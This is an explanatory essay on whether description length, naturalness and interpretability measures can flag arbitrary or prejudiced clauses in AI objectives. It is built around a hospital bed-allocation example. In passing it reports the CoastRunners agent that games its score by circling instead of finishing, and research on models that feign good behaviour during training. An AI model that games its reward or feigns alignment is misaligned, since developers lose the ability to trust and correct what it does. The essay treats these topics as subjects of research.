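# Simplicity and naturalness measures for flagging arbitrary distinctions in AI objectives

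## What makes a distinction in an objective arbitrary

An AI system's objective is whatever its developers build or train it to pursue. It may be a few lines of code that award points, a long document in plain English, or a separate neural network that grades the system's answers. Nearly every objective treats some kinds of cases differently from others. For example, a chatbot's rules may allow adults something they deny children, and a game-playing program may earn points for one kind of target but not another. A case distinction is a part of an objective that does this, and a clause is the text or code that states it.

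Some case distinctions have good reasons behind them, while others come from prejudice, accident or a quirk of the training data. A large system can contain too many distinctions for anyone to check one by one, so an automatic test that looks only at a distinction's form is appealing. Such a test might flag distinctions that take many bits to describe, rely on contrived predicates, or cut across the categories that a trained model has learned. It is an open question whether any of these criteria measures what is wrong with a bad distinction or only how untidy it looks.

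### An allocator of hospital beds

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to allocate beds, and the objective is to give them out by severity of need. Now add one of three exceptions:

- (a) unless the patient has a certain nationality;
- (b) unless the patient refused while competent and informed, or treatment would be futile;
- (c) unless the request was filed on a Tuesday after 1 January 2030.

Most people would strike out (a) and (c) and keep (b). With the plain severity rule, the clauses fill a two-by-two table.

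| | Short to state | Long to state |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | Severity alone, with no exception | (b) Informed refusal, or futility |
| **Unjustified** | (a) Nationality | (c) Tuesday after 1 January 2030 |

The rows rest on ordinary moral judgement. A passport has no bearing on how ill someone is or how much a bed would help, though a hospital might have rules about who pays. Clause (c) would have a reason if the ward were going to close on Tuesdays from 2030, but we assume it will not. The columns are rougher. Clause (a) names a single attribute, while (b) combines several conditions and uses words like "competent" and "futile" that need a lot of explanation. The placement of (c) is the least certain, since a programmer could write it in one line and its bit count depends on the code used.

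### Where the distinctions sit

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists instructions, reward functions, examples, constraints and performance measures as ways designers can express what they want. Three forms matter most here, and distinctions are much easier to find in some of them than in others.

Reward code is the easiest to read. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, and developers often write the function that computes the score by hand. Clause (a) would be an `if` statement that sets the score for admitting a patient to zero when the nationality field holds a certain value. Distinctions that the code only implies are harder to spot than those it states. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives the example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the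 course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. The scoring ranked circling above finishing, although no clause stated that preference. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that in such cases the agent is often optimizing the objective exactly as specified.

A written specification describes intended behaviour, and developers train and test a model against it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that no user or developer can override, a larger set of defaults that they can override, and worked examples near decision boundaries. The distinctions are written in English. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default that discourages abuse, but a user who asks for help with a bomb should not get it. Users under 18 have additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies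 more on judgement and less on rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. Anthropic believes that unexplained rules generalize worse. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that prioritizes protecting itself from blame.

Objectives written in English also leave gaps. Anthropic concedes that its document is likely to be unclear or even contradictory in places, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion in resolving conflicts between principles. Training can therefore introduce a distinction that appears nowhere in the text.

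In a learned reward model there is no text at all. This is a neural network that developers train on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt $x$, and the network learns to give each answer $y$ a number $r(x,y)$. Training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the answer people preferred, $y^{-}$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. $L$ is small when the preferred answer scores well above its rival, whatever feature of the two answers produced the gap. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, point out that the scores alone do not explain which feature that was. Length, formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user can earn reward in place of correctness, according to *BiasReducer* (2026). Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing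 Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, include discrimination among the spurious patterns that reward models exploit. A bed allocator that learned from past admissions could therefore contain clause (a) without anyone having written it. Nor is hand-coding a cure: *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) expects the reward function for any complex environment to be wrong somewhere, whether developers write it or infer it from data.

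### Three complaints under one word

People who call a distinction arbitrary may be objecting to its shape, its lack of a reason, or its inconsistency. The hospital clauses distinguish these three complaints.

The complaint about shape is that the boundary between the two kinds of case is irregular or contrived, so stating it takes many words. The usual metaphor is gerrymandering. The word "gerrymander" dates from 1812, when observers likened a winding district on Governor Elbridge Gerry's map of Massachusetts to a salamander. A category is gerrymandered only relative to a stated way of describing things, since a district that zigzags across a street map may follow a river exactly. The complaint applies to clause (c) and, awkwardly, to clause (b) as well.

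A distinction is morally arbitrary when no good reason supports treating the two kinds of case differently. Administrative law has a version of this idea, the Prohibition of Arbitrariness. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) gives a working definition under which public authorities may not take decisions that lack a sufficient basis, that are disproportionate or plainly mistaken, or whose stated grounds are deficient. This test does not depend on length, and clause (a) fails it despite being only a few words long. A hospital manager might have a motive for (a), such as saving money, but that alone would not justify it.

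Inconsistency is the oldest of the three complaints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view of equality from Plato and Aristotle onwards was that like cases should be treated alike. Researchers who study algorithms now measure inconsistency. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) defines arbitrariness as the instability of an individual decision under changes that should not matter, such as rewording a complaint or reordering the options. It measures this partly as the probability that two stylistic versions of one complaint receive different decisions about money. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses a related notion, self-consistency, which fails when changes in the underlying dataset lead to contradictory predictions about the same case.

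Clause (a) does very well on this sort of test. An allocator that turns away every patient of one nationality is perfectly stable, because its decision stays the same however staff word the request and however often they resubmit it. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* measures systematic differences between groups separately, as disparity.

Two equally ill patients with different passports are alike in every relevant respect, so (a) does treat like cases differently. But this conclusion depends on which respects are relevant. *Equality, Moral and Social* restates Aristotle's rule as a ban on distinctions between people who are equal in all *relevant* respects, and deciding which respects are relevant takes a reason, not a check that outputs are stable. The complaint about inconsistency is therefore either a demand for stable output, which (a) meets, or a claim about relevance, which makes it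 the same as the complaint about reasons. The remaining question is whether a distinction's shape is any evidence that it lacks a reason.

### Flags, false alarms and misses

A flag means that a distinction deserves review, not that it is wrong. A measure can err by flagging a justified distinction (a false alarm) or by failing to flag a morally arbitrary one (a miss).

A crude measure that flags anything with a long description classifies two of the four cases in the hospital table correctly, which is no better than chance. It gets (c) and the plain severity rule right, but wrongly flags (b) and misses (a). This result is weak evidence about the measure, because the example puts exactly one case in each cell by design, and real objectives may not be so balanced. If most long clauses in practice resembled (c) and few resembled (b), length would be a useful warning sign even though it misses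 cases like (a).

Proportions matter in another way too. Imagine a specification with 200 clauses, ten of them morally arbitrary, and a measure that catches eight of the ten while wrongly flagging a fifth of the rest. That is 38 false alarms, so a reviewer who works through all 46 flags finds something wrong in about one of every six. Whether this is tolerable depends on what a review costs and how much harm a missed clause does. (These numbers are invented. Nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

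False alarms waste a reviewer's time, and they can also make an objective less safe if developers respond by deleting clauses. Without clause (b), for example, the allocator sends beds to people who have refused them. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define a proxy reward, one that stands in for the true reward, as unhackable if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true reward. They find that leaving out terms, or overlooking fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes, usually does not produce an unhackable proxy.

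A good flag would have to separate the rows of the table using information about the form of a clause. It should give the same answer when someone rewords the clause without changing which patients it picks out. To work on a learned reward model, it would also need a way to detect distinctions that nobody has put into words. It should also find distinctions that people overlook. People can notice clause (c) on a printed page without a measure, but they might need one if the clause were encoded in a network's weights.

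### The measures and the two views against them

The proposals come from fields with quite different concerns. Information theory supplies description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed code or language. On this approach, a clause that takes many bits to state needs a justification for its length.

The philosophy of induction, the study of when past cases are a guide to new ones, provides a test for the terms an objective uses. Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", a colour word whose application depends on a date. Grue-like predicates group unlike cases together using a contrived condition like this. David Lewis's natural properties do the opposite and mark real similarity. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of the most natural ones. Clause (c) looks bad on this test, and clause (a) may too because it names a particular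 country.

Researchers could use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, to compare a distinction with the categories a model has learned. A network encodes each input as a set of numbers, called a representation, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the input's category from those numbers. A distinction that no simple probe can recover would not match the categories the model has learned.

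Two views deny that any of this addresses the moral question. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, holds that what we want AIs to want has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that specifies it is long. If that is right, a good objective should have irregular boundaries, and clause (b) is the normal case. The other view, from metaethics, is that a distinction is arbitrary when no reason supports it, whatever its shape. One finds arbitrary distinctions by asking what justifies each clause, and even a tidy clause like (a) can lack a justification.

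### What existing tools look for

As of late 2026, no published tool appears to use any of the three measures to flag AI objectives automatically. The tools that examine objectives use other signals. Alignment research does use simplicity measures for other purposes. For example, *Simplicity arguments for scheming* considers whether training favours models that feign good behaviour, and discusses "parameter simplicity", which counts a program as simpler if it uses fewer of a network's parameters.

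Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, automated the search for contradictions and ambiguities in written specifications. They generated over 300,000 queries that force a choice between two values, collected answers from twelve models, and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They used the spread of scores across models as a sign of problems in the specification. When they tested five OpenAI models that share a specification, all five failed a compliance check on 9.7% of the high-disagreement queries, compared with 0.7% of the low-disagreement ones. The judges were also language models and agreed with one another only moderately, but the gap is large enough to suggest that disagreement helps find problems in a specification. This method would probably miss clause (a), which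 is neither contradictory nor ambiguous, so models trained on it should all turn away the same patients. The evaluation suite in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) would probably miss it too, because it measures how well models follow OpenAI's specification, and a model that faithfully enforced (a) would get full marks on a test of that kind.

Work on learned models comes closer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns in text, written as executable true-or-false expressions. A statistical test keeps the patterns associated with a particular label and is repeated on held-out data. The method then makes minimal edits that remove a pattern but preserve the meaning, and checks whether a classifier's prediction changes. On a standard dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other,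 this confirmed that the language model BERT exploited nine of ten candidate patterns and the related model RoBERTa exploited six. *UNMASK* also applies the discovery and statistical stages to preference data for reward models.

He and colleagues study the reward models themselves. Their explainer proposes a behaviour that the model seems to reward. They then rewrite the lower-scoring answer to add that behaviour and the higher-scoring answer to remove it. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls. Even with their best version, explanations pass just under half the time.

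Both methods turn a hidden distinction into something like a clause, which a flag on reward models would need before it could measure anything. But neither measures the clause's length or naturalness. Ravuru and Srivastava prompt for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, and He and colleagues filter for behaviours that appear unrelated to the substance of the answer. Both separate spurious distinctions from legitimate ones by judging relevance, which is much closer to asking for a reason than to counting bits.

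## Measuring a distinction by its description length

To count the bits in a clause, one needs a code, a fixed table that pairs everything one might want to state with a string of 0s and 1s. The more a clause has to specify, the longer its string. Some of that length may be justified if the clause helps explain the decisions people actually make, so one has to measure both the clause's length and how much it helps explain those decisions.

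### Codes and shortest descriptions

A reader should be able to decode a message without gaps between the strings. Suppose four words have the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. The message 110010 can only mean 110, 0, 10, because no string in the table is the beginning of another. A code with this property is a prefix code. The price is that each short string rules out every longer string that starts with it. Giving one word the string 0 uses up half of all the possibilities, and giving another the string 10 uses up a quarter. In any prefix code, the lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ must satisfy the Kraft inequality:

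$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1.$$

For binary codewords of lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 is exactly 1, the most a prefix-free code allows, so a fifth codeword would fit only if one of the others got longer.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use this inequality to define a description length for rules. They point out that at most $2^k$ rules can be $k$ bits or shorter, since each takes up at least $2^{-k}$ of a total of 1. So at most 4,096 rules can be 12 bits or shorter, but up to about a billion can be 30 bits or shorter.

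This scarcity is probably the best argument for treating length as a warning sign. Someone who writes a 30-bit clause has picked it from a huge number of alternatives that have the same length in the code, and should be able to explain why it names Tuesday and not Wednesday, or 1 January 2030 and not some other day. The bit count adds up these choices without requiring any moral theory or knowledge of hospitals. The exception for informed refusal also involves choices that need explaining, such as why it depends on competence and not age. Those choices can be justified, but the bit count does not include the justification.

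The most general measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object on a fixed general-purpose computer. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a very short program can print them. But no algorithm can compute this quantity for every object. Any program that outputs the object gives an upper bound, but it is rarely possible to prove that no shorter one exists. The value also depends on the choice of computer, by up to a constant that may be larger than the entire description length of a clause. Practical measures instead use a restricted code whose lengths are easy to compute.

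### What one clause costs

Let $L(O)$ be the length of an objective $O$ in some fixed code. The cost of a clause $c$ is the length of the objective with the clause minus the length without it:

$$C(c) = L(O \text{ with } c) - L(O \text{ without } c).$$

We can apply this to the hospital beds with a small made-up code. An objective starts with the feature by which the hospital ranks patients, followed by alternating connectives and conditions until END. Each of the four connectives (UNLESS, AND, OR and END) takes 2 bits, and each of the 16 features takes 4. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether the patient refused treatment, needs nothing more. Other features also need a value, which takes 6 bits for one of 64 nationalities, 15 bits for one of 32,768 filing dates (about 90 years' worth), and $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits for a day of the week. No single string is 2.8 bits long, but encoding many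 choices together can bring the average close to that. The date feature means "filed after", and conditions group from left to right.

Ranking by severity alone takes 6 bits, 4 for the feature and 2 for END. An exception goes between the feature and END, so the 2 bits for END cancel when we subtract the length of this rule from the length of the rule with the exception.

| Clause | Connectives | Features | Values | Cost in bits |
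|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Informed refusal, or futility | 8 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| Tuesday after 1 January 2030 | 4 | 8 | 17.8 | 29.8 |

A threshold of 25 bits flags the Tuesday clause but not the justified exception, which falls one bit short, or the nationality clause, which falls far short. Lowering the threshold to 11 bits would flag the nationality clause, but also the justified exception. Each additional yes-or-no condition adds 6 bits, which is enough to reverse the order of the two longer clauses. If the hospital also made an exception for patients whose legal guardian had refused on their behalf, the justified clause would take 30 bits, more than the Tuesday clause.

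A clause's description length also has little to do with how many people it affects. Excluding three nationalities takes 36 bits in this code, so a 25-bit threshold would flag it, although each excluded patient suffers the same wrong as when the hospital excludes only one nationality. If the code has a yes-or-no feature for foreign nationals, excluding all of them takes 6 bits, fewer than any other exclusion so far, even though it turns away the most people.

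The length a clause adds is the difference between the objective's description length with and without it, so it depends on the rest of the objective. In a richer code that allows definitions, two clauses might share a long definition of "competent". Deleting either clause would save only the part that the other does not need, so the lengths measured for each clause separately would sum to less than the length the two add together. If we measure the shortest possible description, adding a clause can even shorten the objective. For example, if an objective already refuses requests filed on any day from Monday to Saturday, adding Sunday would shorten it, because "refuse every request" needs no list of days. An unfair clause can therefore add little length to an objective that is unfair throughout.

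The bit count has to include whatever a clause refers to. "Unless the patient's name is on the list" takes 6 bits if the list counts as a feature, but thousands if we count the names. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, raise the same problem for neural networks. A network could in principle store a body of text in the digits of a single weight, and standard penalties on the size of the weights would not prevent it. They therefore write each weight as a fraction in a prefix code, which gives 0.1 (1/10) a short code and 0.02234 (1117/50,000) a long one, even though 0.02234 is the smaller number. The same code would be useful for objectives with numerical cut-offs. If a hospital gives priority to patients whose risk score is above 0.02234, a reviewer could reasonably ask where those digits came from.

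### When a clause earns its bits

Length by itself ignores what a clause does for the objective. Two-part minimum description length adds a second term to cover this. Given a record $D$ of past judgements, the best rule $H$ is the one that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

the bits for the rule plus the bits for the cases given the rule. If the rule gave a judgement probability $p$, recording that judgement costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A judgement that the rule predicted with certainty is free, a coin flip costs 1 bit, and a judgement that the rule considered a one-in-a-hundred chance costs 6.6 bits. A rule with too few clauses leaves an expensive record. A rule with a separate clause for every patient makes the record free but is as long as the record itself.

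Abudy and colleagues found that this trade-off works well when there is a correct rule to find. They used six small formal languages, such as correctly matched brackets, and started with neural networks that reproduced each language's probabilities exactly or almost exactly. An evolutionary search then altered the networks under different penalties. Under the two-part measure, the final networks came within about 2% of the best possible score on test data for every language. The gap was up to 21% with a standard penalty on squared weights, and up to 39% with only a loose cap on network size.

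The measure did less well on the language with two kinds of bracket, where the search replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits that was 2% off. This shortened the rule by 252 bits and lengthened the encoding of the training data by only about 9. Minimizing description length therefore removed part of a correct rule, apparently because the training examples rarely needed it. It could remove a justified exception that seldom applies for the same reason.

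Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, give a formula for the break-even point. They study whether a robot's model of the world should treat two notations for the same movement alike, but their formula does not depend on which distinction is at stake. Applied to a single clause, it says that the clause is worth including when

$$n \cdot I(Y; G \mid Z) > C(c).$$

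Here $n$ is the number of cases, $Y$ is the judgement, $G$ is whether the case falls under the clause, and $Z$ is everything else the rule depends on. The conditional information $I(Y;G \mid Z)$ is the average number of bits per case that knowing $G$ saves in recording $Y$ when $Z$ is already known.

Suppose a hospital's records show that staff admitted about half the patients at each level of severity, depending on how full the ward was, but turned away every patient of one nationality, which made up 1% of patients. A description without a nationality clause gives each of those refusals a probability of about one half, so each takes about 1 bit to encode. With the clause, they take no bits. The clause therefore saves about 0.01 bit per case on average. It takes 12 bits to state, so it makes up for its own length after about 1,200 cases, which would include about 12 of those refusals.

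Now suppose the exception for informed refusal or futility applies to one patient in 500. It needs 24 such patients to save as much description length as it adds, which takes 12,000 cases. With 5,000 cases on record, the approximate totals are as follows.

| Clause | Patients it covers | Bits saved | Cost in bits | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 50 | 50 | 12 | +38 |
| Informed refusal, or futility | 10 | 10 | 24 | −14 |
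| Tuesday after 1 January 2030 | 0 | 0 | 29.8 | −29.8 |

The best rule for these records includes the prejudice and leaves out the justified exception. It correctly leaves out the Tuesday clause, but only because that clause has not yet applied to anyone. A sensible clause about allocating beds in a future pandemic would also save no description length.

With enough data, the justified exception would save more bits than it takes to state. But more data would also strengthen the case for the nationality clause, because its savings grow with every refusal while its length stays the same. The clause can shorten the description even if the prejudice is not absolute. If one patient in ten belonged to the disfavoured nationality and staff admitted 30% of them, compared with half of everyone else, the clause would save about 0.011 bit per case, and its total savings would exceed its length after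 about 1,100 cases.

This defect is not specific to minimum description length. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes the standard framework, in which cases and labels come from one joint probability distribution and the best possible classifier gives each case its more likely label. A clerk's occasional random slips do not change that classifier, because the correct label is still the more likely one. But a consistent refusal is part of the distribution, so the best classifier reproduces it.

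The guarantees that come with short rules have the same limitation. Yang and colleagues consider a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with $n$ randomly drawn cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

$$\frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the chosen rule in bits. If staff always followed the severity rule with the nationality exception, a rule of 18 bits, then 1,200 cases would be enough to guarantee an error rate below 1.3% with 95% confidence. But "error" here means disagreement with the staff.

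A preference for short rules can also go wrong when all the judgements are correct. Yang and colleagues show that a language model trained on full step-by-step solutions to nested problems may learn a shortcut, such as copying a number that happens to equal the answer in the training examples. The model can then score perfectly on new examples of the same kind but fail when it has to solve one of the inner problems alone. Something similar could happen with the bed records. If every patient who refused treatment or could not benefit from it also had a hospice referral, and nobody else did, then "unless referred to a hospice" would fit the records as well as the justified exception does. Because it takes 6 bits instead of 24, the learner would select it, and would then deny a bed to a later patient who has a hospice referral but wants treatment and would benefit from it.

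Some distinctions in learned models have no basis in the judgements. Karim and Chlon built a task in which the correct answer did not depend on the order of eight numbers. With 1,000 training examples, an ordinary model got 85.8% of answers right, compared with 97.9% for a model that could not see the order. When the numbers were shuffled, the ordinary model's probabilities differed from their mean across orderings by 0.141 on average. With 100,000 examples, this difference fell to 0.024. More data help against accidental distinctions like this one, but not against the consistent prejudice in the hospital records.

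One remedy is to use better judgements. If a panel of careful reviewers decided the cases and never refused anyone because of nationality, the nationality clause would save no bits and the measure would reject it. The reviewers could also choose the cases deliberately. If one patient in five in the test set had refused treatment, then after about 120 cases the justified exception would have saved as many bits as it takes to state. This would be a reasonable way to audit an objective, but the panel would make the moral judgements, and the bit count would only check whether the objective's clauses match the panel's decisions.

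### Compressing real preference data

None of this works directly on a learned reward model or on the human choices behind it, since there is no text from which to delete a clause. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, recover the text by treating it as a compression problem. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse problem starts with the judgements. The aim is to find a constitution $c$ that solves

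$$\max_c \; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n,$$

where $p_o$ stands for the original choices, $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows $c$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match.

Their algorithm first shows a language model a pair of answers and which one the annotator chose. The model suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. The algorithm then clusters near-duplicate rules and keeps one from each cluster. The model applies each remaining rule to every pair, either voting for an answer or marking the rule as irrelevant. Finally, the algorithm discards rules that do not help or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

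On 30 artificial pairs that followed three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 87% of the choices with a constitution and 38% without one. In a test of different constitution lengths, agreement rose from 52% with one principle to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. This illustrates the trade-off between rule and record, since adding principles gains little once the constitution covers the rules that generated the data.

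Findeis and colleagues also used human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, with 65 pairs for finding principles and 65 for testing them. When they reversed all the choices, a constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement from 27% to 66%. When they left the choices unchanged, GPT-4o agreed with 73% of them without a constitution and 68% with one. The model already had preferences much like the annotators', so writing them down did not help. A prejudice that the annotators and the model shared would likewise add nothing to the description length, and it might never appear in the constitution.

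"Compression" is a loose term here because the method limits the number of principles and does not count bits. Recording 65 choices between two answers takes only 65 bits. Five principles of ten words each take 250 bits at an assumed 5 bits per word, so the constitution is longer than the record it is supposed to compress. It would save bits only on a much larger dataset.

Findeis and colleagues ran a larger study to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. One principle was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many backgrounds, this principle applied to 97% of pairs and matched the annotators' choice in 58% of those. It therefore saves about 0.017 bit per pair. If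 the principle takes 50 bits to state, it saves more than that after roughly 3,000 pairs, and PRISM supplied 7,490. The estimate is rough, since it ignores what other principles would already explain, and longer answers may be better in other ways. But few people would defend the principle as stated, and it passes the test on real data just as the nationality clause does in the invented example.

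Biases that affect fewer people are harder to find this way. The default 10% cut-off would remove a rule about a nationality that applied to one case in a hundred, along with any justified exception of the same size. Findeis and colleagues saw no direct evidence of gender or minority bias in their constitutions. They attributed this to small datasets and the focus on broadly applicable principles, and warned against concluding that the data are free of such bias.

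### What the unexplained choices contain

Any choice that a constitution fails to reproduce is part of the residual. Part of the residual depends on who applies the principles, so not all of it reflects arbitrary preferences that no short principle accounts for. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original method, argues that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict.

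Clifford and colleagues tested this with six language models on three datasets, using constitutions of up to 30 principles. They applied each constitution either by having a language model read all of it and decide, or by taking a majority vote across the individual principles. The language model reproduced 64.5% of the annotators' choices and majority vote 60.7%, but the two methods agreed only 73.4% of the time. They then refined the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they had failed. This raised the scores to 65.5% and 64.6%, and the agreement to 78.4%.

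These averages can be used to separate the residual into choices that one procedure reproduced and choices that neither did. Each choice has only two options, so whenever the two procedures disagree, exactly one of them is right. With the original principles, they disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Given error rates of 35.5% for the language model and 39.3% for the vote, both must have been wrong on about 24% of pairs. So nearly a third of the language model's failures were choices that a simple vote over the same principles reproduced. Refinement reduced the disagreement between the procedures, but apparently not the share of pairs that both got wrong, which was still about 24%.

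The wording of a principle is also open to interpretation. When two models both thought one of the original principles applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% when the same model judged twice. Refinement barely changed this. Different models can therefore read the same ten words as somewhat different rules, and the length of the text does not reflect the difference.

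Two related projects use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a text's internal representation as a small number of active features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025) reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal across six datasets. This suggests that the compressible part of human feedback is small, though a few dominant concepts could hide any number of rare ones. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those annotators express. This matters for rare clauses because, if the answers in every pair treat a certain nationality the same way, neither the constitution nor the residual can contain evidence about that distinction.

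When an annotator's choice conflicts with every reading of a constitution, the annotator may have clicked carelessly, followed a justified exception that was too rare or complicated to be included, or acted on an equally rare prejudice. The choice alone doesn't show which of these happened. A common prejudice is unlikely to be found among these choices, because a short principle can capture it. Findeis and colleagues add that several quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that a principle can match annotators' choices without having been their reason. Clifford and colleagues suggest sending a pair for human review when its outcome changes with the procedure or the model. Like Zhang and colleagues' search for disagreement among models, this would help find vague principles but not a clear prejudice.

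## Whether simpler moral rules are more likely to be right

Minimum description length rewards a clause for reproducing people's recorded judgements, even mistaken ones. Statisticians call reproducing the errors in the data overfitting, and some philosophers think moral rules suffer from it. If they are right, a long list of exceptions is a sign of error even before anyone examines them.

### The curve-fitting argument

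Suppose a quantity $y$ equals $x$, but every measurement is off by half a unit. The measurements at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$ are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The best-fitting straight line is $y = x + 0.1$, which misses every point by about half a unit. A polynomial with five adjustable numbers, or parameters, passes through all five points exactly, because its extra parameters let it reproduce the measurement errors. At $x = 5$, where the true value is 5, the line gives 5.1 and the polynomial gives 20.5.

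In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers treats moral cases as data, in place of measurements. Each case pairs a set of plain facts, for example that a doctor could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, with the verdict we hope to get, that the doctor may not do it. A moral model is anything that takes in such facts and gives out verdicts. Unlike a moral law, it does not make anything right or wrong, and it can be useful even if it simplifies. Each exception is an extra parameter. With enough exceptions, a rule can reproduce any set of verdicts, including the mistaken ones, so a perfect fit is poor evidence that the rule is right.

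In medical ethics, many philosophers rely on intuitions specific to health rather than on general ones. Hanson (2002) argues in *Why Health Is Not Special* that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we should prefer simple principles that depend little on context.

The hospital's exception for informed refusal or futility, which took 24 bits to state, shows why. Suppose each intuition about a case is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. If we leave the exception out, we have to record each intuition that supports it as an error, which takes $\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ more bits than recording it as correct. The exception is worth including once these extra bits add up to more than 24.

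| Chance that an intuition is wrong | Bits saved per intuition | Intuitions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 4 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 8 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 20 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 42 |

If intuitions were no better than coin flips, no number of them would be enough.

Hanson also considers cases where a whole region of the data is suspect, so we have to extend the curve into it from regions where the data are better. If we distrusted all our intuitions about medicine, for example, we could still ask how people should share out other goods. People may turn down a meal or a loan, and there is no point in sending food to someone who cannot eat it. We would keep the exception for refusal or futility because the same considerations apply outside hospitals, but we would drop an exception that seemed right only inside them. Hanson thinks this reasoning might, but need not, lead all the way to a very simple principle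 such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

### Kant's extra clause

Powers's main example of overfitting is Immanuel Kant on marriage. One version of Kant's basic principle is that we should treat humanity, in any person, always as an end and never merely as a means. This principle does not mention gender, and if anything it implies that unequal marriage is wrong. Yet Kant accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. Powers does not claim to know how Kant reasoned, but points out that the people around Kant found unequal marriage unremarkable. Anyone who treated their view as data would have had to add a clause about husbands to the general principle.

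Powers objects that such a clause is ad hoc, and that a theory that can fit anything gains little support from fitting this case. Powers also argues that the clause suggests a moral connection where there is none. It makes bad predictions too, since a model that includes it would imply that unequal incomes and an unequal public life are acceptable. Finally, a model adjusted to fit every verdict cannot help anyone find out which verdicts are wrong.

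The hospital's nationality clause looks similar. It is a narrow exception added to a general rule about need to match what staff already do. A reviewer could notice this without having any view about nationality, which is probably the overfitting test's most attractive feature.

But Kant's clause differs from the overfitted polynomial, because the measurement errors varied in both directions while opinion about marriage leaned one way. If Kant had asked another thousand neighbours, most would have told him much the same thing. They would not have objected to the model's bad predictions either, because they also accepted unequal incomes and an unequal public life. The consistent refusals in the hospital's records raised the same problem. The table above assumes that errors are independent. The judgments of eight people who grew up with the same prejudice are closer to one observation than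 to eight, and a reviewer who counts them as eight will think that the prejudice deserves a clause.

### Noise and held-out data

Some moral judgements are noisy. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao gives the example of a policy that people tend to consider safe when told it has a 90% chance of success, and risky when told it has a 10% chance of failure. A rule that matched both reactions would need a clause about wording. A simpler rule is better, even though it means accepting that one of the reactions is wrong.

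The usual protection against overfitting is to set some data aside, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the data set aside. Powers doubts that ethicists can do this, since it is not clear which cases to hold back or whether there are enough good ones to spare. Developers of reward models have enough data, but if the held-out choices come from the same pool of people as the rest, the test will not detect a prejudice common in that pool.

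A deeper problem is that nobody can observe whether a moral prediction is right. If a weather model predicts clouds and the sky is clear, the forecaster can see that the model failed. The closest substitute for moral predictions might be to ask people who are unlikely to share the suspected error. Patients of the excluded nationality would be a good choice in the hospital example, but someone would have to suspect the clause before thinking to ask them.

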